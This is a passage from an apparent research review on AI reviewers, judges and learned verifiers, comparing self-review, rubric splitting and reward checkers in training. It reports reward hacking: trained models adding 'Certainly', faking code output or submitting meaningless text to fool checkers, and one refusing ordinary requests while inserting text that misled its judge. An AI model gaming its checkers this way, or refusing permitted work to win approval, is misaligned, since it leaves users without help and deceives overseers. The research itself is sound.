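In both experiments, models that reviewed their own answers tended to keep their first answers. The results seem to disagree because self-review raised many false alarms in Tanveer's experiment but hardly changed a right answer in Zhang and Shrestha's. Much of that difference disappears when comparing final answers instead of verdicts. Tanveer's Gemini rejected 18 of its 52 right answers but still had 49 of them (94%) at the end.

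Whether keeping the first answer helps depends on whether that answer or the reviewer was right. Gemini's tendency to keep its answers protected it from its own bad criticism. In Zhang and Shrestha's pairs, the same tendency kept much of a better reviewer's knowledge out of the final answer. The reviewers' roles also differed. Tanveer's reviewers only wrote criticisms, and the answering model decided what to do with them, so it could reject a bad one. Zhang and Shrestha's reviewers wrote the final answer themselves, with no later check on their mistakes.

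Tanveer reports a 12-point gain from using gpt-oss-20b as a reviewer but gives no score for it solving the 100 problems by itself, so the gain can't be judged by Zhang and Shrestha's second measure. If gpt-oss-20b would have scored above 64 alone, asking it directly would have been better than using it as a reviewer.

### Frontier models

Zhang and Shrestha used small models and switched reasoning off in their main runs, so the models didn't write out a long chain of thought before answering. They repeated a few mathematics runs with reasoning on. This raised Qwen3-8B's own score from 414 to 482 out of 500, but its score after review was still about three points lower. When Qwen3-8B reviewed the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, it kept 93% of the right answers that only it had, up from 77% without reasoning, and it replaced few of the others with Llama's answer. When it reviewed the stronger Qwen3-32B,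 it lost 21 of 64 such answers, replacing 14 of them with Qwen3-32B's answer. Reasoning seems to make a model less likely to anchor on a weaker author's answer, but there is little sign so far that it helps with a stronger author.

The closest test on frontier models is by Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both with high reasoning effort, write and review solutions to 116 medium and hard programming problems. The reviewer could not run the code and always wrote the final program. The share of programs that passed hidden tests was:

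| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

No combination beat Claude alone. Claude's review raised GPT-5.5's score by 18.1 points, but that still left it 1.7 points, or only two problems, below Claude's own score. The combination also cost about twice as much as asking Claude alone, at 44 cents a problem against 23. Zhang and Shrestha found the same pattern in small models. This result is good evidence that their comparison matters for frontier models too, though it comes from one pair of models and one kind of task.

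It's less clear that anchoring is the reason. The damage that Xiang and colleagues describe came from reviewers changing too much. GPT-5.5 fixed three of Claude's failed programs and broke 13 that worked, in one case by replacing a correct method with a different one that failed. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it included instructions to look for inefficiencies as well as bugs but no separate step for deciding whether to make changes. Some of Claude's help was also fairly superficial, such as a fix that only removed formatting marks that had stopped the grading program from reading GPT-5.5's code.

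GPT-5.5 gained 12.9 points from reviewing itself, while Claude gained nothing. Claude spent more than twice as long on each problem, so Xiang and colleagues suspect that it had already checked its work while writing. Lu and colleagues found something similar in open models. Two families of reasoning models gained almost nothing from verifying their own answers afterwards. These models used phrases like "let me check" in 96% and 73% of their answers, compared with 1–2% for two older families. Self-review will probably add less as more models check their answers unprompted.

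Models do defer to each other when they work as a team. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave planning, coding and checking to separate models with separate access to the files. The checkers, smaller commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, approved 49% of the work that failed the tests. Some approved it without looking at the evidence, and others repeated the coder's claim to have finished. In a version of the test that used only Gemini-3 Flash, removing the checker raised the average score by 5.5 points. That model approved 77% of failing work, the highest rate of any checker, so a better checker might well lower the score by less.

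The teams did much better than a single model on the tasks where the single model had scored lowest, and worse on the tasks where it had done well. This fits the break-even condition, but chance probably exaggerates the pattern, because scores on tasks where the single model was unlucky will tend to rise on any second attempt.

A second model can still help find more errors, even if it shouldn't rewrite the answer. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Claude in a fresh session plus one by GPT-5.4 found 57% of them, compared with 43% for two reviews by Claude. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. The data are also weak because Song could not check the records of Claude's reviews against its original output, and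 the program that matched comments to errors could give credit for naming the right line without identifying the fault.

A frontier model can be a worse judge than a cheaper one from the same company. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, ran a search that repeatedly generated programs and kept those that scored best with visible tests and an AI judge. One task was to merge overlapping time intervals. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another scored highly but failed hidden tests. The judge had found the faulty line and cited it as a reason for full marks. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, only four programs scored highly but failed the hidden tests.

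Gozel then had the judge solve each task before seeing any candidate, a stricter version of the commit-first prompt that Zhang and Shrestha tried. On the interval task, the judge accepted no faulty programs. On a task about reading durations from text, Opus committed to a wrong solution and anchored on it, and the number of faulty programs with high scores rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The success on intervals may have been partly luck, since Opus solved that task in only one of three separate attempts, while Haiku solved it in all three. There were only four tasks, and two were too easy to show any effect. But the check that revealed the problem, asking each judge to solve the tasks and testing its answers, cost only about 15 pence for Opus and 3 pence for Haiku.

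## One strong judge with a long checklist against a weaker judge with short ones

Gozel's cheaper judge beat a stronger one at the same job. A weaker judge can also do better because it has less to do in each call. Developers often give one capable model a piece of work and a rubric (a list of criteria the work should meet) and ask it to judge every criterion at once. In *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) compared this with sharding, which splits the list among several calls to the same model. Splitting long lists usually brought the verdicts closer to those of human experts, sometimes by enough for a weaker model with short lists to beat a stronger one with the full list.

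### Four arrangements with the same judge

The experiment separates the number of verdicts per call from the total amount of computation. Suppose a rubric has 100 criteria and an ordinary call has a budget of one unit, measured in tokens or tool uses. The four arrangements would then look like this:

| Arrangement | Calls | Verdicts per call | Total budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call for all criteria | 1 | 100 | 1 |
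| The same call with a larger budget | 1 | 100 | 25 |
| Repeated full calls, with verdicts combined | 25 | 100 | 25 |
| Criteria divided among calls | 25 | 4 | 25 |

The judge reads the whole piece of work in every call, even when the call covers only four criteria. The single call with the larger budget and the divided calls get the same amount of computation, both in total and per criterion, so they differ only in how many verdicts each call must return. If the larger budget restores accuracy, the judge was short of computation. If only dividing the list restores it, the list was too long. The repeated calls show whether extra opinions help when the list stays the same length.

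In practice the budgets matched less closely. On the research replications described below, the single judge could write at most 8,000 tokens in its larger call, or about 69 per criterion on a list of 116, while the divided judge could write up to 1,500 in each call. The divided judge also had to reread the whole submission in every call. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a single judge could do with much longer reasoning. In the larger call, the single judge was also instructed to work through the criteria one at a time, which affected the results more than the extra tokens did.

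### Research replications

The longest checklists came from *PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether AI systems can reproduce published AI research. It includes several attempts graded by hand, with each criterion marked as met or unmet. Grading so many criteria cost $66 per paper even with OpenAI's o3-mini, the most cost-effective AI judge tested, so there is an obvious incentive to put many criteria into one call.

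Akinwande and colleagues measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. On a submission with 116 criteria, three of Anthropic's models, from weakest to strongest, scored:

| Judge | One call | One call, larger budget | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
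| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Sonnet did better with the criteria split into short lists than the stronger Opus did judging everything at once, and Opus matched it only with the larger budget. Opus was still the best judge when it also had short lists. Splitting the criteria also couldn't make up for a large difference in ability, since Haiku with short lists remained well below Sonnet with the long one.

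The newer Opus 4.8 gained even more from splitting the checklist. With all 116 criteria, it scored 0.79 when each call covered one criterion and 0.60 when a single call covered them all, and the larger budget made no difference. Its single-call score was only 0.63 even with eight criteria, so the length of the list doesn't fully explain the gap. List length explains Sonnet's results better, since its single-call score fell from 0.77 with 16 criteria to 0.55 with 116.

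Groups of criteria may also work better than one criterion per call. In another comparison, Sonnet scored 0.86 with groups of 32 criteria, 0.73 with one criterion per call and 0.70 with a single call. The groups of 32 used about one twenty-third as many input tokens as one criterion per call. But Sonnet's single-call score on this submission was 0.55 in one set of runs and 0.70 in another, so small differences between group sizes may not mean much. On a second submission, with 174 criteria, dividing the checklist raised Sonnet's kappa from 0.05 to only 0.17, which is still too low to be of much use.

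Asking for a structured answer can sometimes work as well as dividing the checklist. Akinwande and colleagues asked a single judge to fill in a table with a supporting quotation and a verdict for every criterion. On legal work, where the lists were shorter, Sonnet did as well with the table as with divided criteria. But on the 116-criterion submission, Opus 4.8 scored 0.57 with the table, compared with 0.62 without it in the same test and 0.74 with the criteria in groups of four.

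### Legal work and clinical trials

For the legal test, Akinwande and colleagues used data from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which practising attorneys scored AI-written answers to 30 real legal tasks. The judge read the full source contract, typically about 34,000 tokens long. In the 13 suitable tasks, Opus 4.8's agreement with the lawyers fell from 0.67 with four criteria per call to 0.54 with twenty. On complete rubrics, its agreement was 0.61 with one call, 0.63 with the larger budget and 0.66 with divided criteria. Those gains are small but statistically distinguishable from zero. Sonnet 4.6 with divided criteria scored 0.62, about the same as Opus 4.8 with the whole list.

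The lawyers' scores are also an imperfect standard. Yang and colleagues created answers at three intended levels of quality and found that lawyers recovered the intended order much better when they compared answers directly than when they scored them against rubrics.

The clinical data came from *ROBoto2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025). Experts had read reports of trials in children and answered 22 standard questions about possible bias, such as whether participants knew which treatment they were getting. Haiku's agreement with the experts rose from 0.34 to 0.42 when it answered one question per call, while the larger budget had no effect. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.47 when it answered all the questions at once, and splitting them up didn't improve its score.

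Opus 4.8 scored 0.41 for agreement with the experts when given all the questions at once, below Sonnet and about the same as Haiku with one question per call. Splitting up the questions didn't reliably help Opus either, so overload doesn't seem to be why the stronger model scored below Sonnet.

This doesn't show that Opus understood the trials less well. Two of Chintalapati and colleagues' annotators assessed the same 20 reports and agreed at a kappa of only 0.40, though they used four answer categories and the test of the AI judges used three. When experts disagree this much, a model can lose points by reading ambiguous cases differently from whichever expert assessed them. Chintalapati and colleagues also found that older models were too cautious, often answering "no information" when the report contained the evidence. Opus 4.8 may do the same, but that is a guess.

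### Verdicts on unchecked criteria

To see what goes wrong in a long call, Akinwande and colleagues had Sonnet 4.6 report its evidence for each verdict and whether it had checked the criterion. The results for three research replications, each judged in a single call, were:

| Criteria | Reported as checked | Unmet criteria flagged | Met criteria wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 174 | 16% | 100% | 74% |
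| 45 | 27% | 100% | 88% |
| 116 | 100% | 97% | 29% |

On the 174-criterion and 45-criterion submissions, the judge by its own account gave verdicts on most criteria without checking them. It caught essentially every real failure but also marked as failed most of the criteria that the work had met, so it would look excellent to anyone who counted only the failures it caught. The checkers in *TeamBench* made the opposite mistake, approving failed work without looking at the evidence.

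The judge itself reported which criteria it had checked, and those reports may be inaccurate. On the 116-criterion submission, it reported checking every criterion but still wrongly flagged 29% of those that were met. Splitting the checklist improved agreement there too, so skipped criteria can't be the whole explanation unless those reports were false.

Akinwande and colleagues explain the results by limited attention. In their model, the chance of catching a fault is the product of three factors: how visible the fault is in the evidence, the effect of the budget per criterion, and the effect of the number of verdicts. The last factor starts to fall once the list exceeds the judge's capacity, which is greater for stronger judges. The formula explained 91% of the variation in Haiku's scores in a test on multiplication problems. But it describes missed faults, and the main error in the audit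 was false alarms. To explain those, the researchers add that an overloaded judge settles unchecked criteria from surface cues and tends to reject when the cues are unhelpful. They also found that overloaded judges are more easily swayed by how work is presented.

Other models can err in the opposite direction. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open judges on medical and scientific answers. Judging all criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and made the smaller judge more likely to pass a criterion, especially early or midway through the list. The larger judge changed much less. The test used the majority vote of three stronger models as the correct verdict, so it is weaker evidence about accuracy than the tests with human experts.

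### When division doesn't help

Splitting the work helps little when each check is easy or needs only a small part of the material. Akinwande and colleagues had Opus 4.8 review bundles of unrelated code patches and measured how often it rated a bad patch as more suspect than a good one. The rate rose from 75% with eight patches in a call to 83% with 64, but fell to 76% when they split the 64 among four calls. Splitting the work also didn't consistently help Haiku and Sonnet check simple facts in biographies against Wikipedia.

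A better instruction can also make it unnecessary to split the checklist. On the multiplication problems, Haiku's kappa fell to 0.51 with 64 problems in an ordinary call, but was 1.00 when the model had a larger budget and worked step by step. On the clinical questions, Opus 4.8 did slightly worse with groups of four than with one larger-budget call. Short lists may not need splitting either. With 16 criteria from the replication rubric, Sonnet scored 0.77 in one call and 0.65 in groups of four.

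The length of the material probably matters as much as the length of the checklist. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, compared six models' verdicts with human labels. On research reports averaging 7,100 tokens, putting several criteria in one call made little difference to accuracy. On records of coding sessions averaging 49,400 tokens, every model lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by ten points or more. The evidence in those records was scattered across edits, tool calls and failed attempts, so the judge had to search a lot of text even for a short checklist.

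Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, likewise found that their main conclusions held whether judges assessed a whole rubric at once or one criterion at a time. They compared inexpensive AI judges with cheaper classifiers, largely on essays, chatbot replies and short dialogues, so the study wasn't designed to find the point where a judge becomes overloaded.

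### Accounts of careful work

AI systems often deliver an answer with an account of the steps they supposedly took, and this account can also raise a judge's false-alarm rate. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that it made some reviewing models too suspicious, although a common worry is that a thorough-sounding account will make them gullible.

The researchers built 19 tasks in which an assistant recommends a restaurant that must meet several criteria. The recommendation was either correct or broke exactly one criterion, and when it broke one, the judge could always see a customer review that revealed the violation. For each task, the researchers kept the recommendation and reviews the same and varied the account of the assistant's work. The judge saw no account, a four-step summary, a walkthrough of every criterion, or a walkthrough with an added claim to have rechecked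 one criterion. When the recommendation was wrong, this claim was about the criterion the restaurant failed. The researchers also varied whether each review named the restaurant it described.

When the reviews had no names, the five judges together caught at least 98% of wrong recommendations regardless of the account. But they also rejected 60% of correct recommendations with either walkthrough, up from 39% with no account.

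Chen and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate a judge's ability to tell good work from bad from its readiness to reject. With h as the detection rate, f as the false-alarm rate and z as the function that converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, the two quantities are

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½ [z(h) + z(f)]

A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a more negative c means a greater readiness to reject. From no account to the most elaborate one, d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.68 and c fell from −0.94 to −1.58. d′ is hard to estimate precisely when detection is so close to 100%, but the judges clearly became stricter. Jin and Chen found a similar effect when they prompted GPT-4o to explain its own verdicts.

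In about 60% of the false alarms, the judge's response included a complaint that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. Adding the restaurant names eliminated that complaint and lowered every judge's false-alarm rate. More elaborate accounts still increased false alarms in the three open-weight models. The rate for Google's Gemma 3 27B, for example, rose from 5% to 30%.

The models differed. Without names on the reviews, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to 96%. The rejection rates of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 rose by only 8 and 11 points, which could be chance. Qwen also stated almost the same confidence when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4 out of 100) as when it rightly accepted one (94.9), so filtering by confidence would not remove its false alarms.

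Chen and colleagues calculate that, when half the recommendations are wrong, a detailed account prevents about seven missed errors per 1,000 items but adds about 105 false alarms. It is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm. If only 5% of the recommendations were wrong, the same rates would raise that threshold to about 285 times.

These numbers come from one kind of task and five models. The two steady models are both from Anthropic, so we can't tell from this study whether size, training or something else kept them steady. The evidence of each error was always visible, so a convincing account may still help to hide errors that are harder to find.

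## Learned checkers that supply the reward in training

A checker that misreads one criterion may give one wrong answer a good grade, but if developers use its grades in reinforcement learning, the same mistake can spread to thousands of answers. In a common version of this training, the model writes several answers to each question, and the training reinforces those that score above the group's average, including any wrong answers that the checker accepts.

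Even a rare mistake can have a large effect. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, give the usual formula for how strongly training pushes each answer:

push = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose a model writes eight wrong answers to a hard question and the checker accepts one of them. Training then reinforces the accepted answer with a weight of about +2.6 and discourages the other seven with a weight of about −0.4 each. If the checker had rejected all eight, their scores would have been equal, so the question would not have changed the model.

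### Random errors and errors a model can learn

A checker's random mistakes mostly slow learning because a right answer still outscores a wrong one on average. The average gap is h − f, the checker's detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. Gupta and Joshi describe this gap as scaling the learning signal, so training still moves in the right direction as long as h is larger than f.

Unlike the break-even condition, this gap doesn't depend on the base rate of error. The invented reviewer that catches 80% of errors and raises false alarms on 10% of sound answers has a gap of 0.70, compared with 0.49 for the simple check. It would be the better choice for training even if very few answers were wrong, provided its errors were random. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and the model still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics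 test, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. But another model collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed.

Egashira and colleagues studied checker errors that a model can learn to trigger or avoid. They trained small models on sums with decimals, where a program can compute the right answer, and planted one fault at a time in the checker. When the checker rejected right answers written in a certain format, the models stopped using that format and eventually did about as well as with a correct checker. When it accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the models added the word, and their arithmetic stopped improving well short of what they could have learned. When the accepted word was "python", the models started writing what looked like computer code and making up its output. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6% in that case, compared with 85.6% with a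 correct checker.

The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes well. Training could collapse when the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, but it only leveled off when the checker accepted them on both sides, even though that let through more wrong answers. False alarms were the main problem in Tanveer's single round of review, but in training they usually do less harm than accepting wrong answers.

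### Correct scores for invented flaws

A checker can also learn bad habits from its own training. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek ran into this problem when it built a model to write and check mathematical proofs. Developers trained earlier mathematics models by checking their final answers against an answer key, but a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and many proofs have no final answer to check.

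Shao and colleagues therefore trained a verifier to read a proof, list its problems and give a score. Mathematicians had scored a set of AI-written proofs 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound overall with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatally flawed. The verifier's reward was

format reward × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|)

where the format reward only checks that the response contains a list of problems and a score.

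The reward in this formula doesn't depend on whether the listed problems exist. Suppose a proof fails because of a gap in its fifth step, and the experts scored it 0. A verifier that instead objects to the valid second step and also gives 0 earns the full reward. Inventing a flaw lowers the reward when the proof is sound, because it leads to the wrong score, but it carries no penalty when the proof is already flawed, much like a guess on the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

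The remedy was meta-verification, which means checking the check. It took three steps:

1. Mathematicians read the verifier's analyses and scored them on whether the problems existed and justified the score.
2. Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these ratings.
3. They trained the verifier again with the meta-verifier's rating as an extra factor in the reward:

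format reward × score reward × meta-verifier's rating

Because the reward multiplies the terms, an analysis that gives the right score for an invented reason can now get zero reward. On held-out proofs, the average quality rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores were as accurate as before. Measuring only score accuracy would have missed this improvement. But the meta-verifier that supplied the reward also produced these ratings, so some of the gain may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier rates highly rather than from better analysis.

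Shao and colleagues then used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, this model tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They based 76% of the model's reward on the quality of the proof and 24% on the quality of its self-assessment. A model that writes a worthless proof can earn 0.24 out of 1 if it accurately describes what is wrong, but earns nothing if it claims the proof is perfect.

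Meta-verification also allowed new proofs to be labelled without mathematicians. The verifier examined each proof many times, and an objection counted only if most of several meta-verification checks confirmed it. This process completely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with expert judgments.

The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Mathematicians, not the verifier, graded these proofs. The results show that a learned checker can supply a useful reward for work that has no answer key, but they reflect the whole system, so we can't tell from them how much meta-verification contributed. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies the same idea to models that check images.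 Its results were better when the verifier drew a box around the fault than when it described the fault in words.

### Grading the reasons as well as the verdict

How often do current models reach the right verdict on a proof for the wrong reason? Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, tested this on 888 AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Experts had marked each proof's errors and separated fatal ones from slips that are easy to repair. Models first had to say whether each proof was valid. A second score also required their reasons to match the experts' notes. Results for five of the eleven models were:

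| Model | Undergraduate proofs written correctly | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reasons | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 64.5% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 21.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 6.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5% | 38.7% | 32.0% | 4.8% |

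Across all eleven models, requiring the right reasons for a rejection lowered the detection rate by 12.3 points on average and the overall score, which balances accuracy on valid and invalid proofs, by 9.0 points. About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections had wrong or incomplete reasons. Claude's rejections were nearly all well founded, but it accepted most of the invalid proofs.

Models that wrote proofs well did not always check them well. Claude was the second-best writer of undergraduate proofs but caught no more invalid ones than gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that wrote about a third as many correct proofs. On 31 doctoral problems used to test both writing and checking, better writers did catch more invalid proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78). They also tended to reject more valid ones, so writing skill had little relation to overall checking skill (0.21). GPT-5.5 wrote the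 most correct proofs for these problems but accepted only 53% of the valid proofs it checked. GLM-5.2, a much weaker writer, had the best balance between catching invalid proofs and accepting valid ones. The exact correlations are uncertain because they come from only eleven models and 91 checked proofs.

GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs in the full test. Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of these rejections to excessive penalties, such as treating a conventional omission or unusual notation as a serious error. The researchers had also deliberately made the test hard by keeping proofs on which an AI verifier had given inconsistent verdicts.

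Kong and colleagues also trained their own checker from a 35-billion-parameter model. Its detection rate on 94 held-out proofs was 67.3% when they rewarded only correct verdicts and 72.1% when they rewarded the reasons too. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it suggests that grading the reasons can also improve the verdicts. They then added more expert-labelled proofs, most of them flawed, which made the checker too harsh. It caught 79.8% of invalid proofs but rejected 43.2% of valid ones. Adding repaired proofs as examples of good work cut the false-alarm rate to 18.6%. The finished checker scored 82.1 overall, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5, so specialised training made up for a large difference in general ability.

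The finished checker reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every reading, a method from Huang, Tang and colleagues' *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (2025). In Kong and colleagues' test, this raised the false-alarm rate by only two points, probably because the readings tended to reject the same proofs. If the readings were independent and each had a 5% false-alarm rate, together they would reject 34% of sound proofs.

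Some false alarms may also be real catches. Huang, Tang and colleagues examined cases where a model had rejected a proof that human graders had passed. Of 20 objections from GPT-5, nine identified critical errors that the graders had missed, nine were minor and two were nonsense. Of 20 from the small Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 were nonsense. The samples are tiny and the researchers were judging their own method. Still, mistakes in the human labels can make a strong checker's false-alarm rate look worse than it is, though it would be unwise to trust every rejection by a weak checker.

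### Fixed rules and model checkers

When a problem has a definite answer, developers can avoid learned checkers and use a program that compares the model's answer with a key. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), first released as "Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers", compared these rule-based checkers with model checkers. It tested both on a fixed set of answers and then used them to train a model.

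On the fixed set, an answer that passed the rules was right more than 99% of the time. But the rules rejected 14% of right answers on average, because they can miss that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same. Huang, Zeng and colleagues therefore had a small language model take a second look at every answer the rules rejected. They tried a general reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, and then a version of it that they had trained specifically to check answers. The last column below is the average score on six mathematics tests of a model trained with each checker, which started at 41.0:

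| Checker | Right answers recovered from the rules' rejections | Second-look acceptances that were right | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | – | – | 55.0 |
| Rules, then general model | 49% | 68% | 57.3 |
| Rules, then specially trained model | 62% | 73% | 55.6 |

The specially trained checker was more accurate than the general one on both measures of the fixed test, yet it produced a worse model. The scores come from the best point in each run, which makes the specially trained checker look better than it was. After about 450 training steps, the rewards it gave rose sharply, while GPT-4o, which Huang, Zeng and colleagues used as an independent judge, found fewer and fewer right answers. The model had learned to submit meaningless text that the checker accepted. On a second set of training problems, the specially trained checker lowered the score from 58.7 to 55.5.

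The fixed test missed this weakness because it contained genuine attempts at the problems. During training, a model writes a huge number of answers, and any kind that gets rewarded becomes more common, so the model can find errors in the checker that genuine attempts would rarely trigger. Special training had made the checker better at judging ordinary answers but easier to fool with some kinds of strange ones. One family of misleading answers fooled it 35% of the time, up from 22% before that training.

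Accuracy itself doesn't seem to be the cause, since another checker, xVerify-3B, was even more accurate on the fixed test and its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout training. xVerify-3B gives a verdict without writing out reasoning first. Huang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a misleading answer more chances to influence the verdict. Larger checkers were also harder to fool, but specializing in mathematics didn't help. In the researchers' tests, misleading answers fooled the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B 1.2% of the time and the mathematics version of the same size 12.0% of the time.

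The general 1.5-billion-parameter checker was also easy to fool when the researchers tested it directly with misleading answers. The model in training never learned to exploit this, perhaps because it was too weak. A stronger model might have, so the 57.3 in the table doesn't prove that the checker was safe.

### The case against relying on rules

Rule-based checkers also make mistakes. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked at 226,000 answers that a popular rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were right. The checker had usually rejected these because of their wording, formatting or notation. Two language models had to agree that an answer was right before it was counted, and a manual check of 200 such answers found only one mistake.

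These rejections slow training by removing the signal from hard questions. If a model gets one of eight answers right and the rules reject it, all eight get the same score and the model learns nothing from its success. Early in training, the rules found no right answer for 50% of questions, when the true figure was 35%. TinyV is another small model that rechecks rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi put its benefit at 2.6 to 2.8 points, for 6% more time per training step. They also note that nobody has reported how often it accepts wrong answers, which matters because all it can do is accept answers the rules rejected.

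The problem is worse outside competition mathematics. Huang, Zeng and colleagues found that on general science questions the rules recognised fewer than 60% of right answers, and that adding a model checker improved the trained model by 3.6 points. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model checker mattered much more when answers were hard to verify. Essays and medical advice have no answer key to compare with, so rules aren't really an option.

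Gupta and Joshi's survey mostly supports the view that rule-based checkers reject too many right answers and model checkers accept too many wrong ones. On one mathematics test, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. But one scoring model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones, and rules that check only part of what matters can be easy to exploit.

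Accuracy on a fixed test predicts the result of training only roughly. In one study, judges with 81% accuracy or less left the model worse than it was before training, and judges with 92% or more improved it. In another, xVerify was far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker, but the model trained with it scored only 0.8 points higher. Chance also affects the result. In an experiment where a model could discover answers that fooled its judge, five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed. The evidence is also lopsided, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from Alibaba's Qwen family.

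### Reasoning judges for chat models

Everyday requests have no answer key, so there is usually no way to tell whether a judge's scores are right. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, got around this by treating the scores of one model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct on a scale from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges to imitate it, some that reasoned before scoring and some that scored straight away. They then used those judges to train chat models and had gpt-oss-120b score the results.

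The table shows how well five judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test, where 100 would be perfect agreement, and how it rated the chat models they trained:

| Judge | Agreement | Chat models by the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Poor |
| The same, with a rubric from gpt-oss-120b for each request | 89.7 | Poor |
| 8 billion, reasoning, trained only on scores | 86.0 | Poor |
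| 4 billion, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8 billion, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

According to gpt-oss-120b, the judge with the highest agreement produced poor chat models, while the one with the lowest agreement produced good ones. When the judges didn't reason, chat models eventually got close to full marks from the judge while their ratings from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Judges that had copied gpt-oss-120b's reasoning did much better, and longer reasoning helped.

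The high ratings were misleading. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. In every one, the model declined an ordinary request and added text that misled the judge into approving of the refusal. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to warn against this didn't help.

The trick also worked on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, another company's test, in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The Llama model scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3, both far more capable models. It scored only 39.1% on the harder general prompts.

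The reasoning judges were better at passing on gpt-oss-120b's preferences, and apparently also its blind spots. A judge that closely imitates the standard will tend to be fooled by the same answers, so agreement between the two is weak evidence of quality. GPT-4.1 had no part in the training and was fooled anyway, which suggests that the weakness is fairly common among judges of that generation. The chat models in the study were small, and two of the three did much worse on Arena-Hard than the other, so other training runs may go differently.

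The success of xVerify, which gives its verdict without reasoning, is compatible with Liu and colleagues' results because the two jobs are quite different. Deciding whether an answer matches a key takes little thought, and reasoning mostly adds opportunities to go wrong. Judging an open-ended answer takes more thought, and a judge that scores it without reasoning may rely on surface features that a model can easily learn to produce.

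### Better checkers and incomplete rubrics

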